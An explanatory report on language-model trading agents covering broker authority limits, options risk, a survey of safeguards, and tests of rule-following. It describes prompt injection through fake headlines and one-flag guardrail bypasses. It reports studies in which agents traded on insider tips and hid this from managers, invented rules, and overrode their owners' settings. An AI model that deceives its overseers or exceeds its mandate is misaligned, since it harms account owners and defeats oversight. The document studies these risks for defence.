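# Risks of language-model trading agents: authority limits, execution speed and human-set frames

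## What is a language-model trading agent?

A language-model trading agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, connected to market data and an interface for placing orders. The owner of an account tells the agent in ordinary language what to do. The agent takes in prices and news, works out what to buy or sell and sends the orders, in some setups without anybody approving each one. Its mandate is what the owner or firm has authorised it to trade, in what size and for what purpose.

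In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) survey 185 studies, nearly all from 2022 or later, and describe the usual design as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores experience, reasons, trades and learns from the result. Older quantitative models mostly just forecast a price or return, and a separate rule or a person turned the forecast into a trade. Academics were building these agents well before 2026, when retail brokers began to let customers attach agents to accounts with real money.

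### The path of an order

In one sample instruction from Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker, the owner asks the agent to rebalance a portfolio to 20% in one stock, ROAR, and 80% in another, HMNI. If the account holds 30 shares of ROAR at $50 ($1,500) and 85 shares of HMNI at $100 ($8,500), the agent has to sell 5 shares of HMNI and buy 10 of ROAR to reach the target.

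The model contains none of those figures, so the operating layer has to fetch them. This layer consists of the settings, prompts, data displays and checks that turn the model's text into orders. Robinhood's connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model call functions in outside services. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate functions that return the portfolio's value and buying power, its open positions, and live quotes for up to 20 symbols. The agent can add news and social media from other sources.

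Outside text can also cause a bad trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. Somebody changes a headline to read "NVDA upgraded", and an agent that picks it up from its news feed notes in its memory that the chipmaker Nvidia has good prospects. Two days later the agent buys 2,000 shares based on that note, and two days after that it buys another 1,000. The position then loses money, and a review begins on the ninth day. The mechanism has experimental support. In AutoRedTrader, one of the studies the paper surveys, researchers generated fake financial news and refined it using the agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

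Once the model has the data, it reasons in text. For the rebalance, this reasoning is arithmetic. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to build a portfolio of little-known companies across the AI supply chain. For that, the model has to decide for itself what counts as little-known, where the supply chain ends and how much of each stock to hold.

The model then makes a tool call, a structured message that names the stock, the side (buy or sell), the quantity and the type of order. Up to this point the model has produced only text. Robinhood provides one function that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places it. The broker's code then checks the order, for example whether the account has enough money. If the agent tries to buy ROAR before selling any HMNI and the account has no spare cash, the order can fail at this check.

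An order that passes goes to an exchange, or to a trading firm that fills retail orders. A market order buys immediately at whatever price sellers are asking. If 6 shares are on offer at $50.00 and the next 4 at $50.05, a market order for 10 shares costs $500.20. A limit order sets a worst acceptable price. With a limit of $49, the agent pays $49 or less per share, and if the price never falls that far, the agent buys nothing.

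The completed trade is called the fill. The broker reports it back, and the account's position in ROAR, the amount it holds, is now 40 shares. The agent's own record should match this position, but it may not. In the Nvidia example, the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares, while the agent's memory has 3,000. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* (2026) describes a real experiment from December 2025 in which an agent sold a position, wrongly treated it as still open, and based further decisions on it.

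### What a position can lose

Forty shares of ROAR at $50 are worth $2,000, which is the most the owner can lose on them. With other kinds of position, the owner can lose more than the position is worth.

Short selling means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. Someone who shorts 40 shares at $50 and buys them back at $45 makes $200 before costs. If the price rises to $120 instead, the loss is $2,800, and the possible loss has no upper limit.

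Leverage is the size of a position relative to the money put up for it. A $5,000 position backed by $1,000 has a leverage of five, so a 10% fall in the price costs half of the $1,000 and a 20% fall costs all of it. The broker or exchange normally closes the position by force before the money is gone, which is called liquidation.

Owners often try to cap losses with a stop-loss, an order or rule that sells once the price falls to a set level. A stop at $45 on the 40 ROAR shares should hold the loss to about $200. After bad overnight news, though, the first buyer in the morning may offer only $40, which would make the loss $400.

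Drawdown measures the fall in an account's value from its peak. An account that grows from $10,000 to $12,500 and then drops back to $10,000 has had a 20% drawdown, although the owner is no worse off than at the start.

How much of this matters for an agent depends on what the broker lets it trade. Robinhood at first limited agents to long positions in shares, meaning shares the account owns outright. By its second-quarter earnings call, transcribed in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Robinhood Markets Inc Earnings Call* (2026), agents could also trade crypto and options, which are contracts that give a right to buy or sell at a fixed price and can expire worthless. The crypto exchange Coinbase says its agents could already trade derivatives at launch. These are contracts whose value follows the price of something else, and traders commonly use them to take on leverage.

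### How an agent differs from a conventional algorithm

A conventional program could do the ROAR rebalance too. It would compute the current share of ROAR, compare it with 20% and trade the difference. Anyone who can read code can read the rule, and the program will place the same order whenever it gets the same prices.

Language-model agents break three assumptions that, according to Ren and colleagues, underlie the existing oversight of trading algorithms. The assumptions are that the logic behind a decision is written down, that the system's only memory is the firm's book of positions, reconciled daily, and that a tested version keeps doing the same thing until somebody makes a controlled change.

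The agent's logic is not written down anywhere. The agent explains its decisions in prose, but the explanation can misstate why it acted or which inputs mattered. The agent also keeps notes and beliefs from one session to the next, as with the Nvidia headline, and these can be corrupted without triggering any risk control. It may also produce a different order when given the same inputs again. Checking for this requires rerunning the decision on the same inputs, and records of such reruns were the least common of the ten kinds that Ren and colleagues looked for in the literature.

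The model usually runs on an AI company's servers, and the company updates it on its own schedule, so a trading firm may be using a different version from the one it tested. Robinhood customers bring agents from outside providers, so an update could change how an account trades even if neither the broker nor the account owner changes a setting.

Language-model agents are also harder to test on past data. A firm can run a conventional algorithm over last year's prices to see how it would have done, but a language model's training data may already include what happened that year. *Profit Mirage*, another study in the survey by Ren and colleagues, found that the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents (return per unit of risk) fell by 51 to 62% once the test period moved past the model's training cutoff. Xia and colleagues count 80 studies that test an agent's trades in a backtest, a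 simulation or a live market, and only 47 of them report explicit transaction costs. Published returns for trading agents probably deserve a fair amount of suspicion.

Xia and colleagues reasonably call conventional machine-learning models black boxes too, since nobody can read the logic of a neural network that forecasts returns. But such a forecast is a number, and a fixed rule determines how it is used. In an agent, the model may also choose the data, the stock, the order size and the order type.

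The wording of the instruction matters at least as much. Another Robinhood sample, to buy $100 of ROAR whenever it drops 2% or more in a day, could be written in a few lines of code and leaves the agent little to decide. By contrast, The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to reduce exposure if volatility increases dramatically. The model then has to decide what counts as "dramatically" and how much to sell. A robo-adviser, the older kind of automated investment service, makes no such judgment. The customer answers a few questions at the start, and the service allocates the money among a preset list of funds and rebalances from time to time.

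### Advising, proposing and trading alone

Brokers give models three degrees of authority. The lowest is advice, where the model analyses and recommends, and a person places any order. Coinbase's in-app Advisor works this way, and the broker Webull offers a read-only mode in which an outside agent can research and watch but not trade.

At the next level, the agent prepares an order and waits for approval. Finder reports in a guide to Robinhood's service that agents built inside the Robinhood app have trade approvals on by default.

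At the highest level of autonomy, the owner sets a strategy and provides the money, and the agent places orders without a person reviewing them first.

According to Robinhood, an agent can place trades without confirmation if its owner has told it to act without asking. One sentence in a chat may therefore be enough to move an outside agent from proposing trades to making them on its own.

### Who offers access, and how many people use it

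Robinhood opened to outside agents on 27 May 2026 with a beta service that uses a dedicated account holding only the money the customer moves into it (Robinhood, 2026). Coinbase for Agents followed on 11 June (SiliconANGLE, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, 2026). Webull, Public and SoFi offer similar products, though SoFi's runs predefined rules that the customer has reviewed, which makes it closer to a conventional algorithm. By September the German broker Scalable Capital had also opened its platform to the major AI assistants.

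The best numbers come from Robinhood. The company counted more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July, according to The Information, against 27.7 million customers. Its second-quarter report, as relayed by LCX, listed nearly 100,000 accounts holding more than $100 million, or roughly $1,000 each. Those accounts belong to at most about 0.4% of customers. On the third-quarter call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that the accounts held over $250 million and that customers could now run agents inside the app, without an outside tool such as Claude Code or Codex (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese).

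On the same call the company said its platform held close to $400 billion in total, so agents hold about 0.06% of the money. Sums of that size are very unlikely to move the stock market, and for now the person most exposed to a Robinhood agent's mistake is its owner. But the assets held by agents more than doubled between the two reports. The figures also exclude agents that people connect to accounts elsewhere through ordinary programming interfaces, and any that trading firms run internally.

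### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000 and a mandate to hold large US companies, without borrowing, for the long term.

The agent can exceed its mandate. For example, it might buy on credit, or buy an option because that looked like a cheap way to get the same exposure. FINRA, the body that US brokers fund to regulate their industry, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond what the user intended and that their chains of reasoning are hard to audit afterwards.

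The agent can also do harm within its mandate. For example, it might act on a false headline and put all $10,000 into a single large US company. Unless the owner has limited how much can go into one company, every order is permitted, so comparing orders with permissions won't reveal the problem.

An agent can also act too slowly or too quickly. If it spends thirty seconds reasoning about a crash, it may sell near the bottom. The delay between a market event and the agent's order is called latency. An agent stuck in a loop can send the same mistaken order dozens of times before its owner responds. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and be hard to stop in real time.

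One error can lead to more than one of these. If the agent with the phantom holding tries to sell the shares a second time in an account that allows short selling, it can open an unauthorised short position with no limit on the loss. In a long-only account, the broker's code rejects the order and the mistake costs nothing. If the agent instead holds off buying because it counts the phantom shares as part of the portfolio, it sends no order for the broker to reject, and the owner's portfolio doesn't match the instruction.

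## How much can an agent do without a person, and what can it lose?

As the phantom holding showed, how much an agent can lose depends heavily on which trades the broker lets it make. The differences between brokers are clearest in options trading.

### How options work

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, on or before an expiry date. A put option gives the right to sell 100 shares at the strike. The buyer pays the seller a premium at the start and can let the option lapse.

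Suppose a stock trades at $100 and an agent pays a premium of $300, or $3 a share, for a call option on 100 shares with a strike price of $105. The premium is the most the buyer can lose. If the stock is at $115 on the expiry date, the option is worth $1,000 and the agent makes a profit of $700. If the stock only reaches $104, the option expires worthless and the agent loses the $300, even though it correctly predicted that the price would rise.

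Sellers keep the premium but take on an obligation. A put seller may have to buy 100 shares at the strike, even if the shares have become worthless. A call seller may have to deliver 100 shares at the strike, and one who doesn't own them must first buy them at the market price, which has no ceiling. Traders call a sale uncovered, or naked, when the seller hasn't set aside the shares or cash to meet the obligation.

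Some ways of selling options are less risky. In a covered call, the seller already owns the shares. In a cash-secured put, the account holds enough cash to buy the shares at the strike. In a spread, the seller also buys a second option that limits the loss on the first.

### The missing leg

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses a spread to show how much a small change to an order can cost. An agent expects a stock to stay above $100. It sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95 and the same expiry, collecting a net $1 a share, or $100 per contract. If the stock ends above $100, both options (the "legs" of the spread) expire worthless and the account keeps the $100. If the stock collapses, the account has to buy shares at $100 but can sell them at $95, so it loses $5 a share less the $1 it collected, for a maximum loss of $400 per contract.

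Suppose the agent leaves out the $95 put. It still expects the stock to hold up and still trades one contract, but its losses keep growing if the stock falls below $95.

| Stock price at expiry | With the $95 put | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $90 | −$400 | −$900 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The agent loses $9,900 only if the shares become worthless, so the $80 row is a better guide to a more ordinary large loss. The example also assumes that the agent keeps $1 a share with or without the $95 put. In a real market, it would keep more than $1 if it didn't buy the put, which would make the maximum loss slightly smaller but also make the trade look better as long as nothing went wrong.

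If the agent makes the same mistake with calls, the loss has no limit. An uncovered call with a strike of $100, sold for $1 a share, costs $4,900 if the stock goes to $150 and $19,900 if it goes to $300.

Wang and Saxena are mainly worried about an attacker who publishes text describing the protective $95 put as a drag on returns. But an agent could also drop the put without an attacker's influence. The put expires worthless most of the time, so an agent told to improve its results could review its trading history and correctly conclude that the put has been a waste of money. An agent could also lose the protection by sending the two legs as separate orders and having only the sale go through, or by closing the put first when it exits the position.

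Human traders have also lost heavily on uncovered options. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped by 18%, a fund that sold uncovered options on gas told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe their broker more.

A supervisor who only checks whether the agent was right about the stock won't catch the missing leg. A limit on the number of contracts won't catch it either, since the number is one in both cases. The two orders differ in their worst-case loss, which anyone can calculate exactly from the legs before the order is sent. The largest possible loss from any order an agent can send is therefore a good measure of its authority.

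### Twenty-six systems

Wang and Saxena used this measure on agents that brokers and developers offer. Six searches of GitHub, the main code-sharing site, returned 765 separate projects. A keyword filter cut these to 468, and reading them left 215 in which a language model influenced options trades. The excluded projects included 114 that were not trading systems and 52 options bots that did not use a language model to make decisions.

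Most of the 215 projects are very new and have few users. Developers created 198 of them in 2026, and 129 in the two weeks around an online hackathon whose lead partner was the broker Alpaca. On GitHub, 161 of the 215 have no stars, which users give to projects they like.

The researchers then scored 26 systems in depth, including some from outside the GitHub searches. They took all eight broker interfaces and both academic systems they found, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine smaller projects. They picked those nine to cover a range of designs, so the totals for all 26 are not an estimate of what a typical agent can do.

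For each system, they graded 18 safeguards, such as calculating the maximum loss before a trade or having a kill switch that stops trading without relying on the model. A safeguard earns full marks only if code, configuration or the broker's policy enforces it outside the model. It earns partial marks if it is only an instruction in the prompt, is optional, or can be cleared by the agent itself. They also recorded how far each agent can act alone and the riskiest position it can open, then used fixed rules to derive the worst reachable loss from these two.

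| | All systems (26) | Broker interfaces (8) | Open source, 20+ stars (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Can execute with no mandatory human step | 17 | 6 | 7 |
| Can reach unbounded loss | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Of the 17 systems that can execute orders with no mandatory human step, ten have no gate. The other seven have one that the agent can clear or the owner can leave switched off. Only three of the 26 systems require a person to approve every order under all documented settings.

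The last row of the table makes the brokers' limits look stronger than they are, because Wang and Saxena count a mandatory human approval as a pre-trade limit. They record no cap on size or loss for Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, two of the three brokers with full marks, so only tastytrade has full marks for a numerical limit. Webull's software contains limits on the value and quantity of an order, but neither of the functions that check options orders applies them.

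Only four of the 22 systems that can place orders calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before entering a trade. None of the 26 systems authenticates the text it reads or checks its market data against an independent feed, so a false headline could reach the model in any of them. The best protection is in projects that hardly anybody uses. One hackathon entry with no stars enforces eight safeguards outside the model, while no broker interface enforces more than three.

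Wang and Saxena scored the systems from public documents and code. They did not run the agents or measure losses, and they found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent. They graded each system on its most permissive documented settings and assumed the highest options approval an account can have, which many customers presumably lack. A safeguard that a broker runs but doesn't document counts as missing. One person did the initial scoring, a language model helped to score the 13 systems added later, and nobody graded the set independently. For the 13 systems with unbounded loss, the scores therefore mean that such a loss appears possible from the public documents and code, under the riskiest settings. The sample excludes trading firms' private systems.

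### What four brokers let an agent sell

Alpaca and Robinhood both rule out uncovered options. Alpaca gives agents one interface for shares, funds, crypto and options with several legs. According to Wang and Saxena, the interface doesn't check for uncovered options, but Alpaca's brokerage rejects them for every customer.

Robinhood's documents are inconsistent about whether an agent may sell options. Wang and Saxena found a support article that describes agents as buying options only, while the technical description of the order tool also lists covered calls, cash-secured puts and spreads. The tool's description roughly matches the levels in Robinhood's *Placing an options trade*, where Level 2 customers can buy options and sell covered calls, and Level 3 adds spreads with limited risk. Finder reads the documentation as allowing long positions only. Neither the support article nor the tool's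 description permits selling uncovered options.

A missing leg can still cause a large loss under a ban on uncovered options. If an account holds $10,000 in spare cash, selling the $100 put without buying the $95 put counts as a cash-secured put, which Alpaca allows and which can lose $9,900. The ban does ensure that the account already holds the money to cover the loss, so the owner can't end up in debt to the broker. This protects small accounts. The average Robinhood agent account held roughly $1,000 in the summer, far too little to secure a put at $100.

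tastytrade, a US broker that specialises in options, has no such ban for agents. If the account's options level allows uncovered sales, the agent can make them. Interactive Brokers, which serves many professional traders, took the same approach in the design that Wang and Saxena scored: the model could draft any options order that the account had approval for, and the highest level includes naked calls. Both brokers let the agent inherit a permission that the owner obtained on the strength of their own experience and finances, which says little about the software.

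| Broker | What the agent may sell | Who confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Covered calls, cash-secured puts and spreads at most | The owner by default, but the owner can waive it |
| Alpaca | Covered calls, cash-secured puts and spreads | Nobody, as far as the broker's interface is concerned |
| tastytrade | Whatever the account's options level allows, including uncovered options | The agent itself |
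| Interactive Brokers | Whatever the account's options level allows, in the design scored; "supported trades" in the newer autonomous mode | The owner until October 2026; eligible clients can now waive it |

Robinhood reaches far more ordinary investors than any other agent service with published figures. In September, it began offering millions of users its own in-app agents, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Finder reports about 200,000 customers with agent accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades.

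The owner can waive the default approvals. *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for agents, lists continuous or scheduled trading as coming soon. The agreement for the in-app agent lets it act on a prompt or "autonomously when enabled". Robinhood states that it does not supervise or monitor the outside agents that customers connect. Its strongest limit is probably that an agent can trade only in a separate account, though it can read all of the customer's accounts.

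Alpaca's function for placing options orders sends them straight to the brokerage. Glama's *Place Option Order*, a copy of the function's description in a tool directory, has the label "Destructive", which an AI app can use as a cue to ask the user first. Whether it asks depends on the app and its settings. Alpaca says the assistant prepares the actions a customer requests "instead of acting on its own", but Wang and Saxena found no confirmation step in the code to enforce this.

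### A confirmation the agent gives itself

tastytrade has the most elaborate confirmation process of the four, and it works without a person. *MCP Server*, tastytrade's documentation for its agent connection, describes two steps. The agent first submits the order as a dry run, and the server checks it and returns a single-use code, called a token, that expires after 60 seconds. The agent then submits the real order with the token. The server ties the token to a fingerprint of the order, so the agent can't test an order for one share and then send one for a thousand.

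This does catch some mistakes. An agent can't place an order without previewing it, and the preview may include a warning that leads the model to revise or cancel the order. But if the agent has already decided to drop the $95 put, it submits the $100 put alone for the dry run, receives a token, and submits the same order again. The server accepts the second order because the check only establishes that the agent submitted the same trade twice within a minute.

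Customers could easily misread tastytrade's announcement, which says that any action that places or changes an order "requires a separate confirmation before it is sent". Many would take this to mean their own confirmation. The AI app asks for permission the first time it uses each tool, but the customer can choose to allow the tool from then on. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart* instructs agents to get explicit human approval before trading real money, but the server connects to real accounts unless the owner sets it to the practice environment. In the server's disclosures, tastytrade expressly allows for unattended trading and makes the customer responsible for it.

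The server also rejects any order that would use more than $50,000 of the account's buying power, unless the owner changes the figure. For an uncovered option, the buying power used reflects the margin (the deposit the broker requires), which is much smaller than the possible loss. Suppose the margin on one uncovered $100 put is $2,000, roughly the usual level in the US for a stock at that price. An order for 25 contracts would then be within the limit, but it could lose up to $247,500.

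In several open-source projects, a single setting or call is enough to get past the safeguards. In one, the model places a real trade by setting a value called "execute" to true. In another, a person has to approve each order over the chat service Discord, unless whoever starts the program adds a documented option named "jesus-take-the-wheel". In a third, the agent can overwrite all the guardrail settings with one call.

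### What a person sees before approving

Interactive Brokers started with a much firmer rule. Its August 2026 page, *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, says the model drafts an instruction, which the customer reviews and submits in a separate tab of the broker's own platform. "Instructions never become orders automatically," the company promised. FX News Group's *Interactive Brokers adds ChatGPT and Grok* reported that the broker had extended these drafts to options and futures in June. Because the agent could not submit an order itself, the customer's review was a real check, which tastytrade's token is not.

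Wang and Saxena nevertheless put Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, which both required approval for every order, among the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss, because requiring approval doesn't restrict what the customer can approve. For example, a customer who expects a spread might receive a draft with the protective leg missing. The draft would still show an option sale and some income for the account, as a spread would, so the customer would have to notice that the other leg is absent. Human approval limits how often an agent can act, but the loss on a single approved order can be as large as the account's permissions allow.

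Options also involve numbers that a person can't easily check. An agent might justify a trade by saying that the stock's implied volatility, the size of the price swings that option prices imply, is unusually high. The customer can't confirm that from a price chart, and has to redo the calculation or take the agent's word for it.

On 21 October Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced Autonomous Trading, which lets eligible clients authorise a connected AI to submit trades in stocks, options and exchange-traded funds based on criteria the clients define. Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, reports that the individual trades don't require approval. The company's announcement refers to "supported trades", so the service may well exclude uncovered options even for clients who can sell them by hand. Under Wang and Saxena's rules, the new service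 raises the number of systems that can execute trades with no mandatory human step from 17 to 18, and the number of broker interfaces that can do so from six to seven out of eight.

When a person still approves the trade, the confirmation screen could be much more useful. Wang and Saxena recommend sending the confirmation through a channel the agent doesn't control, tying it to the exact order, and showing a maximum loss calculated by the broker. A customer who expected to risk $400 would then see the maximum loss of $9,900 before approving the trade.

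## Do agents keep to limits written in their instructions?

Once an owner lets an agent trade without approval, some of its limits may exist only in the text that the model reads before it trades, such as "keep a fifth of the money in cash" or "never hold more than five positions". The broker's code usually doesn't check these limits, so it will accept an order that breaks one. Tests from 2026 suggest that models follow written limits most of the time, but break them too often for an owner to rely on the text alone. An agent can also lose a lot of money without breaking any instruction.

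### 3,505 accounts with real money

Probably the most detailed record of agents trading with real money comes from DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day crypto event in February and March 2026. Users deposited ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into 3,505 accounts, and agents used it to trade 12 memecoins, joke tokens with no business behind them. Users could change their agent's settings, pause it or withdraw uninvested money, but they couldn't choose its trades.

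The operator, DX Research Group, wrote both the study of the event, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), and a second paper that adds its next fleet of agents. The group therefore chose what to measure, and its main thesis, that the operating layer matters more than the model, suits a company that builds operating layers. However, the group reports many failures and states plainly that the later fleet lost money.

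Each owner had five sliders, from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification, and could also write a strategy in ordinary language. The operating layer combined all this with prices, positions and recent notes into one prompt. Roughly every five minutes, the model read the prompt and had to buy, sell or observe (do nothing). Code enforced a few limits, including a maximum trade size and a list of permitted tokens, but the sliders and the strategy reached the model only as text.

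The company spent about three weeks before launch revising the prompt and compared versions by replaying 3,000 saved market situations. In these tests, agents justified 57% of their sell decisions with rules that didn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" and "Rule A". The agents could see their earlier decisions and treated them as precedents. The 57% share fell to 3% after the developers removed law-like wording from the prompt, told the model that past decisions were context and not precedent, and forbade invented thresholds and named rules.

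Other failures came from the layout of the prompt. When the sentence about the 2.3% trading fee was in the eighth paragraph, agents cited it in 3% of their reasoning. When the developers moved it to the first paragraph, without changing the model or the wording, agents cited it in 74%. Fees became the leading reason in 32.5% of decisions not to trade. That share fell below 10% when the developers placed the fee next to the tokens' usual daily price moves of 10–50%.

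Agents may also treat numerical guidance or limits as targets. The developers gave agents at each activity level loose guidance on how often to observe without trading. The model took these figures as targets, and agents on the highest activity setting traded on 8.3% of turns, less than the 10.7% for agents on the middle setting. The model also treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target, and some agents kept rebalancing towards a third.

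The repairs did not fully prevent fabrication once the event began. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report fabrication in 13.3% of live trades, falling to 6.1% over the three weeks. These figures cover all trades, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3% rate for sell decisions. Among decisions to do nothing, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%. A check can't reject those decisions because they send no order, but an agent that invents a reason to keep a falling token can still lose money.

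### When settings and text disagree

In DX Terminal Pro, an owner could give an agent conflicting instructions, for example by setting the trading activity slider to 1 and then writing "catch every breakout". The prompt ranked high-priority strategy text above the sliders, so the agent should have followed the text. In early tests it often didn't, because the guidance on pacing came first in the prompt and the model applied it before reaching the exception. The developers moved the exceptions ahead of the rules they were meant to override.

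During the event, the slider settings still affected trading more than the strategy text did. Among agents on the lowest activity setting, those with insistent strategy text traded on 3.95% of turns, compared with 1.51% for the others. Agents on the highest setting traded on 16.8% of turns.

By contrast, when the strategy text called for more trading, agents in the later fleet, DXAP, routinely traded far above the frequency their owners had set, even though DXAP had the same five sliders. Between June and August 2026, it had 500 to 599 agents trading perpetual futures, a kind of derivative with no expiry date. Most accounts traded $10,000 of pretend money at live prices, while a few users traded real money.

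The owner with the slider at 1 and the eager strategy would therefore have had an agent that traded little in the first system and a lot in the second. Neither agent would clearly have disobeyed, because the owner's instructions conflicted. Software could catch some of these conflicts before trading starts. Barton and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks for a permanent holding but chooses the shortest holding style.

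### Losses within the mandate

The leverage figures from DXAP show how an agent can do damage while following its settings. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving over the previous 24 hours.

| | Calmest sixth | Wildest sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price move (standard deviation) | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 | 5 |
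| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return per position | −0.11% | −0.98% |

The median leverage was also 5 in the four groups between the calmest and the wildest. At that leverage, a price move of about 20% against the position uses up the collateral. If hourly moves are independent, the typical daily move is about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the wildest. A 20% move would therefore be extremely rare in the calmest group, but only a little over twice a typical day's move in the wildest. To take the same risk in the wildest assets as in the calmest, the agents would have needed a leverage of about 0.9, which means borrowing nothing. Instead, the median position was larger in the wildest group ($5,000) than in the calmest ($3,500).

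None of this requires an agent to breach its limits. Each level of the risk slider changed leverage by about 0.4, and when the strategy text specified a leverage, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. An agent that uses a leverage of 5 because its owner asked for it is following its mandate, which didn't cover what to do when the market became five times as volatile.

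Only 205 of the 6,400 positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses. Of the 205, 128 (62%) combined a momentum strategy, which follows recent price moves, with the trading-frequency slider at 5. About 11% of all positions used that combination, and roughly 18% of those were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% of the rest. None of the 411 momentum positions with a lower frequency setting were liquidated. Owners chose their own settings, so the comparison can't prove that the slider caused the losses, but the positions belonged to 70 different agents, so a few unusual agents don't explain the pattern.

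The simulation also closed losing positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have, and it filled every order at the current price. With real money, liquidations would probably have come sooner and cost more.

To reduce the risk, the operator used the prompt to have the model calculate and state its liquidation distance, or how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position. Agents did this on 45% of entries but chose the same position size as they did without it. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of positions with a stated distance and 1.2% of the rest. The calculation itself presumably did no harm. Barton and colleagues think agents were more likely to mention the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

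Calculating the liquidation risk didn't help because leverage came from the settings, and the calculation had no effect on the order. An agent could correctly write that a price move of just under 20% would wipe out its collateral, then open the position at a leverage of 5 anyway. In a paired comparison, automatically closing each position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain did improve the result, by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60% of that improvement came from avoided liquidations. The improvement was not enough to make the fleet profitable.

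### The insider-trading test

Leverage is a matter of judgement, but some instructions forbid an action outright. In the best-known test of such a ban, in 2023, the safety organisation Apollo Research set up GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as a trading agent. The agent, called Alpha, invested for a fictional firm named WhiteStone (Fortune, 2023). The messages and trades were also simulated.

The trading agent Alpha learned of a coming merger that was not yet public. According to Inquirer Technology's *AI bots can lie and perform insider trading*, employees told the model that trading on such information was against the rules, and it agreed that it should comply. After someone suggested that the firm was struggling, the model bought the shares, reasoning that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk". The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and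 lying, say researchers* reported that, when asked, the model denied using inside information.

According to Ren and colleagues' summary of the published results, GPT-4 used the tip in most runs and generally concealed this from its manager. Forbidding illegal trades in the strongest terms made them very rare but didn't eliminate them. GPT-4 is long out of date, and its rates are weak evidence about current models.

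Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the prompt behind this result supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, and argues that the model may only have been continuing the story it was given. That seems a fair criticism of the claim that GPT-4 had deceptive aims of its own. It is less reassuring for someone with a trading account, because a real deployment also gives the agent a role, a profit goal and sometimes pressure from a worried boss.

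Shkolnikov reused parts of the scenario on two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, starting after the illegal trade. Both models were more inclined to deny the tip when the manager didn't already know about it and could therefore be misled. The difference was 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, but it shrank to 8 and 1 when the questions were framed negatively.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the scenario on seven open models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, instructions and type of pressure. They also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third made the trade and reported to the manager.

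| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded, hid the reason and kept hiding it when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| Traded on the tip when the firm's survival was at stake | 41.5% | 95.6% |

Ethical instructions worked much better on single agents than on teams. When the firm's survival was at stake and the instructions stressed compliance, teams traded on the tip and kept up the deception in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents. This may be because the trading agent received the tip as part of a colleague's recommendation. Owners who add a second agent to check the first may get less protection than they expect, at least if both agents share the same goal.

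This study tested Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek versions from 2024 and early 2025, which are well behind the best systems of late 2026, and another model judged the results. Training the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, reduced the rate of sustained deception in teams from 62% to 30%, and a further stage of training reduced it to 15%.

Other follow-up studies had mixed results. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), most responses to 149 insider-trading prompts were refusals. But the prompts were separate, and a model that refuses a direct request may act differently midway through a long task. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 recent models as company agents, and most suppressed evidence of fraud to protect profits, although some resisted. None of these studies runs the full trading scenario on the strongest closed models of 2026, so they don't show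 how often those models would trade on the tip.

### Ordinary rules and newer models

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether much newer models follow routine market rules. Each agent received $100,000 of simulated money, 30 trading decisions and a prompt containing the rules. The researchers added price jumps of 15% so that the rules would come into play, and code checked every order.

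Averaged across sessions, GPT-6 Astra broke a market rule with 8.0% of its orders, Claude Fable with 11.5% and Kimi K3 with 11.8%. Astra's average was lowest mostly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, which counted as sessions without breaches. Among sessions with at least one order, the averages work out to about 14% for Astra, 13% for Claude Fable and 14% for Kimi K3.

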